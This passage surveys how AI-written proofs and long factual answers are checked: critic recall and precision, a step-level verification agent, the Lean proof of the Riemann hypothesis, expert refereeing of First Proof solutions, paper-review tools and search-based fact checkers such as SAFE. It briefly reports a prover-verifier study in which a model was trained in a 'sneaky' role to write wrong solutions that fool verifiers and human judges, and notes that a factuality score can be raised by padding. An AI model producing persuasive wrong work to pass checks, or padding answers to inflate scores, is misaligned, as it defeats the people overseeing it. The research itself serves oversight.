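With 24 errors, a recall of 0.54 is about 13 errors and a recall of 0.66 is about 16, so the improvement is about three errors. The precision figures depend on the referees having found every error, and the researchers used only proofs whose overall verdict the referees agreed on. The figures are still useful to a rater. If about 77% of critiques are valid and the rater accepts 90% of the valid ones and half of the others, about 86% of the accepted critiques will be valid, though the critiques will still miss about a third of the errors.

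### The cost of more runs

Rejecting a proof if any run finds an error raises recall, because another run can only add objections. It lowers precision for the same reason. Suppose a single run flags a wrong step with probability r and a sound step with probability f. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of k runs flags the step is:

wrong step: 1 − (1 − r)^k

sound step: 1 − (1 − f)^k

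For example, take 100 steps, of which 20 are wrong, with r = 0.5 and f = 0.05.

| Runs | Wrong steps flagged (of 20) | Sound steps flagged (of 80) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 50% | 71% |
| 2 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 75% | 66% |
| 4 | 18.8 | 14.8 | 94% | 56% |
| 8 | 19.9 | 26.9 | 99.6% | 43% |

The second run finds five more wrong steps and adds about four false alarms. Going from four runs to eight finds about one more wrong step and adds 12 false alarms. The best number of runs depends on how serious a mistake would be. An author checking a paper before publication may be willing to read 27 false alarms to find every error, but a hurried rater may start to ignore the alarms.

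Real runs are less independent than this. On the First Proof errors, a second independent run would have raised recall from 0.66 to 1 − 0.34², or about 0.88. Repeated runs of the modular method raised it only to 0.71, and repeated runs on the original proofs barely raised it. The modular runs all used the same translation, which probably made them more alike, but that can't explain the result on the original proofs, which weren't translated. The model doesn't seem to recognize most of the errors that one run missed.

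A developer can limit the false alarms by checking each reported flaw before combining the runs. DeepSeek's labelling procedure does this by requiring most of the meta-verifier's examinations to confirm an analysis. The review stage of Pseudo-Formalization has a similar purpose but happens once per run. Neither check can find a flaw that no run reported.

### An agent that has to justify every step

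*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, published in June 2026, describes a different way to catch errors that look like background knowledge. An agent has to write out every deduction in full, rather than look for flaws. For each deduction, the agent lists what it takes from the proof, what it takes from the wider literature and which trivial facts it uses, and it must give a proof or a precise source for everything from the literature.

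Each deduction starts as "open" and can become "verified" or "flawed". To call a deduction flawed, the agent has to point to something specific, such as a false statement or an inference that doesn't follow. Being unable to justify a difficult step isn't enough.

The agent then checks the suspected flaw again in a confirmation phase. If the objection concerns only wording or an unstated convention, it reopens the step. The agent accepts a proof once it has verified every step and rejects it once it has confirmed a flaw. It also rejects a proof after five consecutive attempts without progress, and a rater then gets a list of unfinished steps instead of a critique.

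The test used 21 proofs of First Proof problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid. For an invalid proof, a method had to reject it and identify a wrong step. The figures are averages over three trials.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Correct in total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reading the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4 reading the whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
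| Codex 5.4 reading sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Strict step-level agent, using Codex 5.4 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The agent was the only method that never accepted an invalid proof, but it judged no more proofs correctly overall than the same model reading one sentence at a time, because it rejected one more invalid proof and one more valid one. Ten invalid proofs are also too few to show that the agent rarely accepts them. An agent that accepted one invalid proof in five would still reject all ten about 11% of the time.

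All three other methods missed the error in one of the invalid proofs. The proof presented as general fact a false rule about how the Euler characteristic (a number that describes the shape of a space) changes when one infinite space covers another. The agent needed a proof or a source for this rule before it could verify the step.

The three valid proofs that the agent failed to accept all depended on unstated conventions. Two inverted the diagonal entries of a matrix. The matrix was described in the problem as positive semi-definite, which allows zeros on the diagonal, and the agent objected that zeros can't be inverted. Specialists assume that these entries are positive. The objection resembles the valid critique of x² = 3x, and a rater would have to know the convention to see why the objection fails here.

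The third proof relied on a property that specialists assume about a certain kind of group. The agent accepted this proof after receiving the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

The confirmation phase is meant to remove objections like these. The experiment didn't include a version of the agent without that phase, so it doesn't show how many other false objections the phase prevented.

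The test may also be contaminated, because the problems and experts' comments on many of the answers were already public. The researcher discarded runs in which the agent had visibly come across this material. As a further check, Gemini 3.1 Pro was given a simple instruction to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, and it classified all 21 proofs correctly. The paper suggests that Gemini may have seen the public material in training. If it did, the results are weak evidence about which method is best. Otherwise, a one-line prompt did better than the agent.

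### Proofs that a program can check

All these methods rely on a language model to judge ordinary prose, so they can reduce errors but can't rule them out. A formal proof can be checked without that judgement. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking.

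The largest recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function, ζ, that determines how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for any person to read, as the Hindustan Times explained in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems, written and reviewed by mathematicians.

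Their certificate answers four questions:

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared the proved theorem with a separate file containing Mathlib's statement |
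| Is every step valid? | Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

Programs could settle the last three questions, but the first one needed people. A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it has no way of knowing what mathematicians wanted the statement to mean. Fortunately the statement is short. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the definition, which takes two lines of code. In words, it is:

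> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½.

A person checking this definition has to confirm that it makes the right exceptions. The negative even numbers are known zeros of ζ that the hypothesis excludes. ζ is undefined at 1, but Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so the definition excludes that point too.

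A small change to the theorem's statement could have made it irrelevant to the Riemann hypothesis. If it had covered only numbers with a real part greater than 1, where mathematicians have long known that ζ is never zero, Lean would have accepted a short and correct proof. The definition of ζ needs the same care, because a proof about some other function would also pass every automatic check.

The statement was written before the proof, which helped because neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose a version that was easier to prove. Loeffler and Stoll, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), had already described how they and others added ζ and the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files used in the build were identical to the official ones, so nobody had altered a definition. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which matters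 because Lean accepts axioms without proof, and a false one could make it possible to prove anything.

The checkers themselves could contain bugs. The Xena mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that Lean had such a bug in 2026. Separately written checkers reduce the risk, because two of them are unlikely to share a bug. One such checker took only 28 minutes to check the whole proof on a large computer. Two others come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is consistent.

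Most formal proofs get less scrutiny. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. According to a passage from the Xena post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a rater who saw that the paper came with Lean code that compiled could easily conclude that a program had checked the conjecture, which would be a false acceptance even though the checker had made no mistake.

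A formal proof is also of limited use as a critique. Lean may reject a step because of a bad translation into code rather than a mistake in the mathematics, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found with many of their automatic labels. A 17-million-line proof that Lean accepts shows that the theorem is true but doesn't help a reader understand why.

Many theorems also involve ideas that formal libraries don't yet contain. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already had every definition its statement needed. When a model has to write new definitions to state a theorem, people have to check each of those as well.

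## How well people judge proofs and reported errors

Most critiques of proofs are in ordinary prose, so someone has to decide whether each one is right. Experts who referee AI-written proofs seem to agree on nearly all serious flaws, though even they find some reported gaps hard to settle. Much less is known about how often people who judge proofs accept a wrong critique.

### Why a reported error should be easier to check

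A person looking for an error in a 40-step proof may have to check every step, but if they are told that step 23 is wrong, they have to check only that step and whatever it uses. Barkallah and colleagues split proofs into modules for much the same reason.

Readers can check some critiques without knowing the field. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written proof about maps between four-dimensional rectangles that stated two false inequalities on its first page. A referee pointed out that enlarging both rectangles by a factor c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. Because both sides are positive and grow at different rates, neither inequality can hold at every size. A reader only needs to work out the two powers to confirm this.

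Rejecting an invalid critique can take longer than confirming a valid one. One counterexample is enough to confirm that a step is false. But to reject the critique "this step does not follow", the reader has to work out why it does follow, which may require an argument the proof left out.

### Refereeing research proofs

First Proof's first batch of problems, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and it taught the organizers how hard checking can be. Some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said the AI systems made mistakes that no human who understood the terminology would make. A referee therefore can't treat fluent technical language as a sign of competence.

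For the second batch, the organizers ran four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, which produced 39 solutions. They recruited 30 specialists, three per problem, from names the problems' authors had suggested, and assigned two or three to each solution. The referees met at Harvard for two days in June 2026. They didn't know which system had written which solution, and could question each other only to clarify the mathematics. Each wrote a report and recommended one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The editors then settled on one verdict per solution.

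Referees classified revisions as minor or major by how easy an error was to fix. Revisions were minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix the error without anyone needing to review the correction. Referees had to make this judgment before anyone had written the correction.

Many of the errors involved citations. One solution quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and Guth's paper doesn't contain it. All three referees noticed. A solution to a problem about an equation with random noise made a subtler error. It cited a real result but claimed it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows a negligible set of exceptions. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. All three referees recommended rejection, but Abouzaid and colleagues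 note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

Definitions can also be hard to check from outside a field. One solution about von Neumann algebras, a topic in functional analysis, used an invented definition of the property it had to prove and cited a paper written before the real definition existed. A reader who accepted the definition could check every later step without discovering that the argument had nothing to do with the problem. A missing definition can be harmless, though. Another solution used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement and judged the mathematics correct, so a critique that called the term undefined would have been accurate but would not have shown that the proof was wrong.

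The hardest gaps to judge were those that someone might be able to fill. One solution relied on a claim about matroids (structures that generalize independent sets of vectors) and cited two sources for it, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They spent a lot of time looking for a proof and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. In another case, a referee thought the approach was right but estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix the write-up.

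How serious a gap is also depends on the grading standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) treats a missing nontrivial argument as a substantial error in an olympiad solution. In a First Proof solution, which is research-level, the gap is minor if the solution states the claim it needs and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has verified a reason why that route fails. The critique "Lemma 3 has no proof" could therefore point to a substantial error in an olympiad solution but a minor one in a First Proof solution.

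### How often referees disagreed

Abouzaid and colleagues describe unanimous recommendations for at least 21 of the 39 solutions. They also describe two solutions on which referees disagreed by one grade. One was the matroid solution. In the other case, one referee called the solution essentially flawless and a second asked for minor revisions.

Barkallah and colleagues later kept only 16 of the 39 solutions for their benchmark, but disagreement among referees was not the only reason for exclusion. They first discarded every solution from one system whose proofs had many errors. Of the rest, they kept only those that every referee thought needed major revisions or that every referee thought essentially flawless. This also excluded any solution for which every referee recommended minor revisions.

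The discarded system was probably Princeton's Momus, which had nine of its ten solutions rejected. If so, the editors rejected or asked for major revisions to 13 of the other 29 solutions, the same number as the flawed proofs in the benchmark. So the referees apparently agreed about every solution with a serious flaw, and the solutions that were dropped had verdicts of minor revisions or better. This agreement is encouraging, but the referees were specialists working in the same room, and they could have agreed on a wrong verdict.

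Refereeing also took a lot of labour, as the 30 referees wrote at least 78 reports, with at least two on each solution. For the third batch, in October 2026, the organizers scored solutions from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this made the burden of reading an incorrect proof part of the evaluation. A system called Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems and scored zero on those five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

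### Human errors on competition proofs

Competition problems require less specialist knowledge, and researchers have graded many more solutions to them. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges grade 5,062 model-written proofs of 1,010 problems as correct or incorrect. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. They finished in four weeks, or about 14 proofs per judge per day, so they can't have spent 90 minutes on each proof as Hard2Verify's annotators did. They had official solutions when available, and could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted.

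Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. This figure measures agreement, not accuracy. If each judge is wrong with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − p)² + p²

If two judges agree on 90.4% of verdicts and make errors independently at the same rate, each would be right about 95% of the time. The true error rate could be higher than 5%, because a subtle flaw that fools one judge is more likely to fool the other, so that both agree on the wrong answer.

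Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which the average also does not show. About 57% of the proofs in the corpus were flawed. If all the disagreements came from overlooked errors, and the judges overlooked them independently, each judge would have accepted about 9% of the flawed proofs.

GPT-5's verdicts matched the human labels 90.8% of the time, which Dekoninck and colleagues consider equal to human performance. The same arithmetic supports this, because if 5% of the labels are wrong, a model whose mistakes are independent of those errors would need to be right about 95% of the time to match 90.8% of the labels. However, 2025 models wrote the proofs and about 84% of the problems were at high-school level, so both the judges and GPT-5 might do worse on newer or harder proofs.

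### Judges who see a model's objections

After the first several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini summarize each proof for the judges. The summaries listed possible problems, such as a logical gap or a missing step, but gave no verdict. The judges reported that the summaries made them much faster and better at finding errors.

Dekoninck and colleagues also checked whether the summaries had biased the judges. They compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is only weak evidence against bias, because useful summaries should also have increased agreement wherever o4-mini was right. The lack of a difference could therefore mean that the summaries had little effect of any kind. The mix of problems also changed during the project.

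Similarly, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek ran their verifier several times on each proof and showed experts the problems it reported. This worked well enough that they later automated the reviewing too, but they don't report how much time the experts saved or whether the experts' grades became more accurate.

No controlled experiment seems to have compared how well people judge the same proofs with and without model-written critiques. It would need sound proofs as well as flawed ones to reveal false alarms, just as STORYSUMM needed sound summaries.

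The closest substitute is to have people check a list of reported errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, and a second pass to remove false alarms. About half of the mistakes it reported across 2,500 papers were mathematical. The researchers checked all 316 reports from 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%.

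That percentage is the share of reports the checkers accepted, which equals the critic's precision only if the checkers made no mistakes. Suppose they accepted 95% of the valid reports. The critic's precision would then be about 74% if they accepted 50% of the invalid reports, and about 86% if they accepted 10%. Bianchi and colleagues could have estimated how often the checkers accepted invalid reports by adding false ones to the list, but they didn't.

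Checkers who confirmed a mistake sometimes disagreed with GPT-5 about how much it mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, GPT-5 rated 76 as potentially substantive and the checkers rated 86 that way, but only 62 were rated that way by both.

Experts reject some invalid reports. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed 29 proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong. They confirmed 26 errors and overturned three. In those three cases, the judge had compared the proof with a longer human one that also covered a cube, and marked the proof wrong for omitting the cube, which wasn't part of the problem. A rater who compared the two proofs without rereading the problem could have made the same mistake.

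### Authors who receive criticism of their own proofs

The largest trials have given critiques to the people who wrote the proofs. In November 2025, Google researchers offered authors a review from an AI tool before the authors submitted to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Only the authors saw the review. The researchers repeated the trial in January 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports what the authors said afterwards.

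| Survey answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Tool found a theory error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

Some of the errors were serious. One team had missed a simple bug for months and had to change or add seven or eight pages. Another author needed two hours to write out an easy fix. *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026) describes a similar case from an undergraduate summer research programme in Duluth, Minnesota, where an AI editor found a gap in a proof that a human reader might have taken several weeks to find.

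The tool's developers ran the survey without a control group, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond. One of the figures is in doubt, because *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 73.3% instead of 90.7% for the share of ICML authors who found the feedback very or mostly helpful.

Almost all the STOC authors said they would use the tool again, although only a little over half thought its feedback was mostly factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among their most common complaints. Authors can probably tolerate these because they know their proofs well enough to dismiss many bad objections quickly, and because finding one real error before submission matters a lot to them. A rater who has never seen the proof would need longer to check each objection.

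*Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors who received the tool's feedback could readily tell useful points from invented ones because they were experts. This is plausible, but nobody independently checked the objections these authors dismissed. Authors want their proofs to be right, so they may have rejected some valid critiques, and the survey counts only the errors they acknowledged.

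Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues designed the tool to limit the amount of checking people have to do. In their example, a model lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of including the critical one. Someone would have to check about 100 reported problems to find one critical error, which would take nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each. Their tool divides the paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and finally merges duplicate reports and uses web searches to catch invented theorems and papers.

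### Solutions that are easier to judge

The way a solution is written also affects how well people can judge it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the model's training, especially for problems the model often got wrong.

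Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller verifier could check. In its "helpful" role, the model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on solutions from both roles so that it learned to reject the sneaky ones.

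Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained only for right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

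The contractors had no critiques, and 45 seconds is far too short for a research proof. Barkallah and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to harder mathematics by training models to write proofs in modules from the start. A rater could then check a reported error against the premises listed in the original proof, without the risk that a translation had changed them.

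## Checking long answers claim by claim with a search engine

A rater can refute a bad step in a proof by reasoning, but checking a factual claim requires outside evidence, and a long answer may contain dozens of claims. Researchers have therefore had language models split an answer into claims and look each one up with a search engine. When the model rejects a claim and gives its reason and a link, a rater can check this critique by following the link.

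### From a paragraph to a list of labels

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about Marie Curie with this invented paragraph, which contains deliberate errors:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903, and she is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences. Her daughter Irène also won the chemistry prize. She shared it with her husband in 1935. On New Year's Eve 1897, Marie skipped dinner to finish an experiment. Her notebooks will stop being radioactive in about 1,500 years. No scientist has been more inspiring.

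The checker splits the paragraph into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check as one fact. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, drops any that evidence can't settle, searches for evidence on the others and labels them. If every step works, this is the result:

| Atomic claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported | Biographies agree |
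| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Supported | Biographies agree |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903. | Contradicted | Her 1903 prize was for physics, and the chemistry prize came in 1911 |
| Marie Curie is the only person to have won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences. | Supported | The list of winners |
| Irène Joliot-Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. | Supported | The list of winners |
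| Irène Joliot-Curie shared that prize with her husband in 1935. | Supported | The list of winners |
| Marie Curie skipped dinner on New Year's Eve 1897 to finish an experiment. | Undecided | No source mentions it |
| Marie Curie's notebooks will stop being radioactive in about 1,500 years. | Contradicted | Half of any amount of radium is still there after about 1,600 years |
| No scientist has been more inspiring. | Dropped | This is an opinion |

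Each step can also go wrong. A checker that splits too finely might turn the third claim into "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903". Both are true, so the checker would miss the error. If a checker drops a qualifier and shortens the fourth claim to "Marie Curie is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes", it will find that Linus Pauling also won two, for chemistry and peace, and report an error in a correct sentence.

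Rewriting can attach a claim to the wrong person. "She shared it with her husband in 1935" refers to Irène, but a checker might replace "she" with "Marie Curie", who had died the year before. The checker can also make mistakes when choosing which claims to drop. If it keeps the opinion about inspiring scientists, it will find no proof and may count the sentence as an error. It will miss a real error if it drops the sentence about the notebooks because that sentence concerns the future.

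The search step can also go wrong on the notebooks, because many popular web pages repeat the figure of 1,500 years. A checker that finds three of these pages will probably label the claim as supported. To reject it, the checker has to look up radium's half-life and work out that more than half of the radium would remain after that time.

The last step goes wrong when the checker treats missing evidence as evidence that a claim is false. The New Year's Eve story is made up, but a true story could be just as hard to find if it appeared only in a letter that nobody had put online.

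Mistakes add up across the five steps. If each step handled 95% of claims correctly and the mistakes were independent, only about 77% of claims would get through all five without a mistake.

### SAFE and its score

Jerry Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the search-based version of this method, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. An earlier method, FActScore, split biographies into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia. SAFE used GPT-3.5 to split an answer into claims, make each one self-contained and drop those irrelevant to the question. The model then wrote several Google searches for each remaining claim, one after another, and decided whether the results supported it.

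To test SAFE, the researchers ran it on about 16,000 claims that people had already labelled for FActScore. SAFE agreed with the human labellers on 72% of them. The researchers then judged 100 of the disagreements themselves, with full access to the internet. SAFE was right in 76 cases, the human labellers were right in 19, and both were wrong in the other five. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with about $4 for the human labels.

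If SAFE and the human annotators were right whenever they agreed, these figures would imply an accuracy of about 93% for SAFE and 77% for the annotators. But the researchers didn't review the claims on which the two agreed, and both may have made the same mistakes there. Some of SAFE's advantage may also come from having more evidence, because it could search the whole web while the annotators worked from Wikipedia. Professional fact-checkers might also have done better than these hired annotators.

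SAFE's labels feed into a score for the whole answer. Let S be the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones. K is the number of supported claims that a reader would want, which the researchers have to choose. Then:

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of the answer's claims that are supported, rather than the share of a critic's reported flaws that are real. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Without recall, a model could get a perfect score by stating one safe fact. An answer with 40 supported claims (S) and 10 unsupported ones (N) has a precision of 0.8. If full recall requires 64 supported claims (K), its recall is 40/64, or 0.625, and its score is about 0.70.

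Any choice of K is somewhat arbitrary, and the formula can reward padding. When S is no larger than K, it simplifies to:

score = 2S / (S + N + K)

Adding a claim raises this score on average if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score, so an answer that scores 0.70 gains from any claim with more than a 35% chance. If the model adds 48 claims and only half of them are supported, S rises to 64 and N to 34, and the score rises from 0.70 to 0.79, though a reader would probably not consider that an improvement. Repeating a true fact in different words also raises S unless the checker removes duplicates.

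SAFE also has no separate label for contradicted claims. In the paragraph about Curie, S would be 5 and N would be 3. One of those three claims, the one about New Year's Eve, only lacks evidence, but it counts the same in the score as the false claim about the Nobel Prize.

Later criticism has focused on which claims the checker should examine. Song's *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation* describes VeriScore, which separates verifiable claims from unverifiable ones before it searches. Human annotators preferred VeriScore to FActScore and SAFE in 93% of cases. This suggests that people often found the older methods' handling of claims unhelpful, but it doesn't show that VeriScore's verdicts are more accurate.

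### Why a supporting citation is not enough

Many long answers now come with citations, so instead of searching the web, a checker can open the cited page and see whether it supports the sentence. But a false sentence can pass this test if the cited page contains the same error. The sentence about Curie's notebooks, for example, would pass if it cited one of the pages that give the figure of 1,500 years.

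A citation check shows only whether the source supports the sentence. Someone still has to decide whether the source is right, and a second page that agrees may not help if both copied the claim from the same place. A true sentence can also fail the check if it cites a page that doesn't mention the claim.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) uses 100 claims on five topics that attract misinformation to score separately how credible an assistant's sources are and how well its answers match them. An assistant that faithfully repeated unreliable websites would score well for matching its sources but badly for their credibility. Of the four assistants tested, Perplexity had the most credible sources.

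Citation checks also skip any sentence without a citation. In *DeepResearchEval* (January 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed a checker that looks up both cited and uncited claims. They applied it to reports by "deep research" systems, which search the web at length and write up what they find. The checker splits a report into segments and lists the verifiable statements in each, such as those involving a number, a date or an event. An agent built on GPT-5-mini then searches for evidence on every listed statement. The agent also sees the surrounding segment and the original task, so it may notice if a statement has lost a qualifier.

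Unlike SAFE, the checker has three labels. "Right" means the evidence supports the statement, "Wrong" means it contradicts the statement, and "Unknown" means there isn't enough evidence to decide. Wang and colleagues used the checker on 900 reports, 100 from each of nine systems, and collected most of the reports in August and September 2025. The table gives the average numbers per report for five of the systems.

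| System | Statements | Right | Wrong | Unknown | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 47.7 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 16.2 | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 76.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.3 | 34.8 | 6.2 | 16.4 | 60.7% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 16.1 | 58.9% |

All nine systems had more Unknown statements than Wrong ones, about 1.8 to 3.9 times as many. The share right counts both as failures, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many statements were true. Even if every Right and Wrong label is correct, the true share of Perplexity's statements could be anywhere from 59%, if all the Unknown ones are false, to 85%, if they are all true. For Manus the range is 82% to 96%.

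The share of statements that are right also doesn't reflect how much a report covers. Gemini and DeepSeek have almost the same share, but Gemini's reports contain more than three times as many supported statements. With K = 64 and these averages, SAFE's formula would give Gemini about 0.87 and DeepSeek about 0.43. Neither measure accounts for how important the statements are.

Four experts labelled 80 statements to test the checker, which agreed with them 73% of the time when Wrong and Unknown counted as the same label. An expert then re-examined 20 disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and sided with the checker in 14 of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the checker's more exhaustive searching. The re-examination is weaker evidence than the similar result for SAFE. With only 20 cases, the checker could plausibly be right in fewer than half of all such disagreements. GPT-5.2 also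 comes from the same family of models as the checker, so the two may make some of the same mistakes.

A checker that searches beyond the cited pages is more likely to find a better source, such as a table of half-lives. But a rating of "Right" still means only that the statement agrees with the sources the checker found and relied on.

### How OpenAI's system cards count errors

Developers now use search-enabled checkers to measure how often their own models get facts wrong. They publish the results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety and performance. OpenAI's cards show how the method has developed since 2025.

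For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company collected answers to prompts that were typical of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access then looked for minor and major factual errors. OpenAI published these results for answers written with web browsing turned on:

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
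| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column, the number of correct claims, serves a similar purpose to recall in SAFE. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors and only slightly fewer correct claims. The other new model, gpt-5-main, had a lower error rate than GPT-4o but also made fewer correct claims.

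To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that it had extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI's staff then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The three validations are strikingly similar:

| Checker | Agreement with people | Outcome when someone reviewed disagreements |
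|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 72% of about 16,000 claims | Checker right in 76 of 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | 73% of 80 statements | Checker right in 14 of 20 |
| OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 | 75%, number of claims not given | Checker tended to find more real errors, no figure given |

In all three, people and the checker disagreed on about a quarter of the claims, and a review mostly favoured the checker. This is reasonable evidence that search-enabled models can do at least as well as the people in these tests. The evidence would be stronger if independent experts had settled the disagreements without knowing which labels came from the model, and had also reviewed a sample of the agreements.

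Agreement of 75% is also hard to interpret when errors are rare. In the ChatGPT test, the grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as wrong. If the claims that people judged were typical, and everyone chose between "true" and "false", 25% disagreement would mean that the grader accepted and people rejected at least 12% of all claims. Either people wrongly rejected many claims, the grader missed many errors, or the sample contained unusually doubtful claims. OpenAI's inspection is evidence against missed errors, but the published figures aren't enough to determine the cause.

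As with proof verifiers, missed errors and false alarms can offset each other in the total error count. The measured error rate may therefore be accurate enough to compare two models even when many of the critiques behind it are invalid.

The GPT-5 card also describes a test on public prompts, some of which came from the SAFE paper. OpenAI's o3 model listed up to about 100 claims per answer, and other runs of o3 checked them in groups of ten, with up to three searches per claim. Each verdict was "true", "false" or "unsure" and came with links, excerpts and an explanation, so a "false" verdict is a fairly complete critique. OpenAI reports no comparison with people for this version of the pipeline.

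The published instructions for o3 include a safeguard against bad rewriting. The checker receives the original answer as well as the list of claims, and is told to count a claim as an error only if the evidence against it also contradicts the original answer. In the Curie example, this rule should stop the checker from reporting an error caused by the lost qualifier about two sciences. OpenAI also warns the checker that when a model without web access says it can't find information about a topic, the claim-listing step may turn this into a claim that no information exists.

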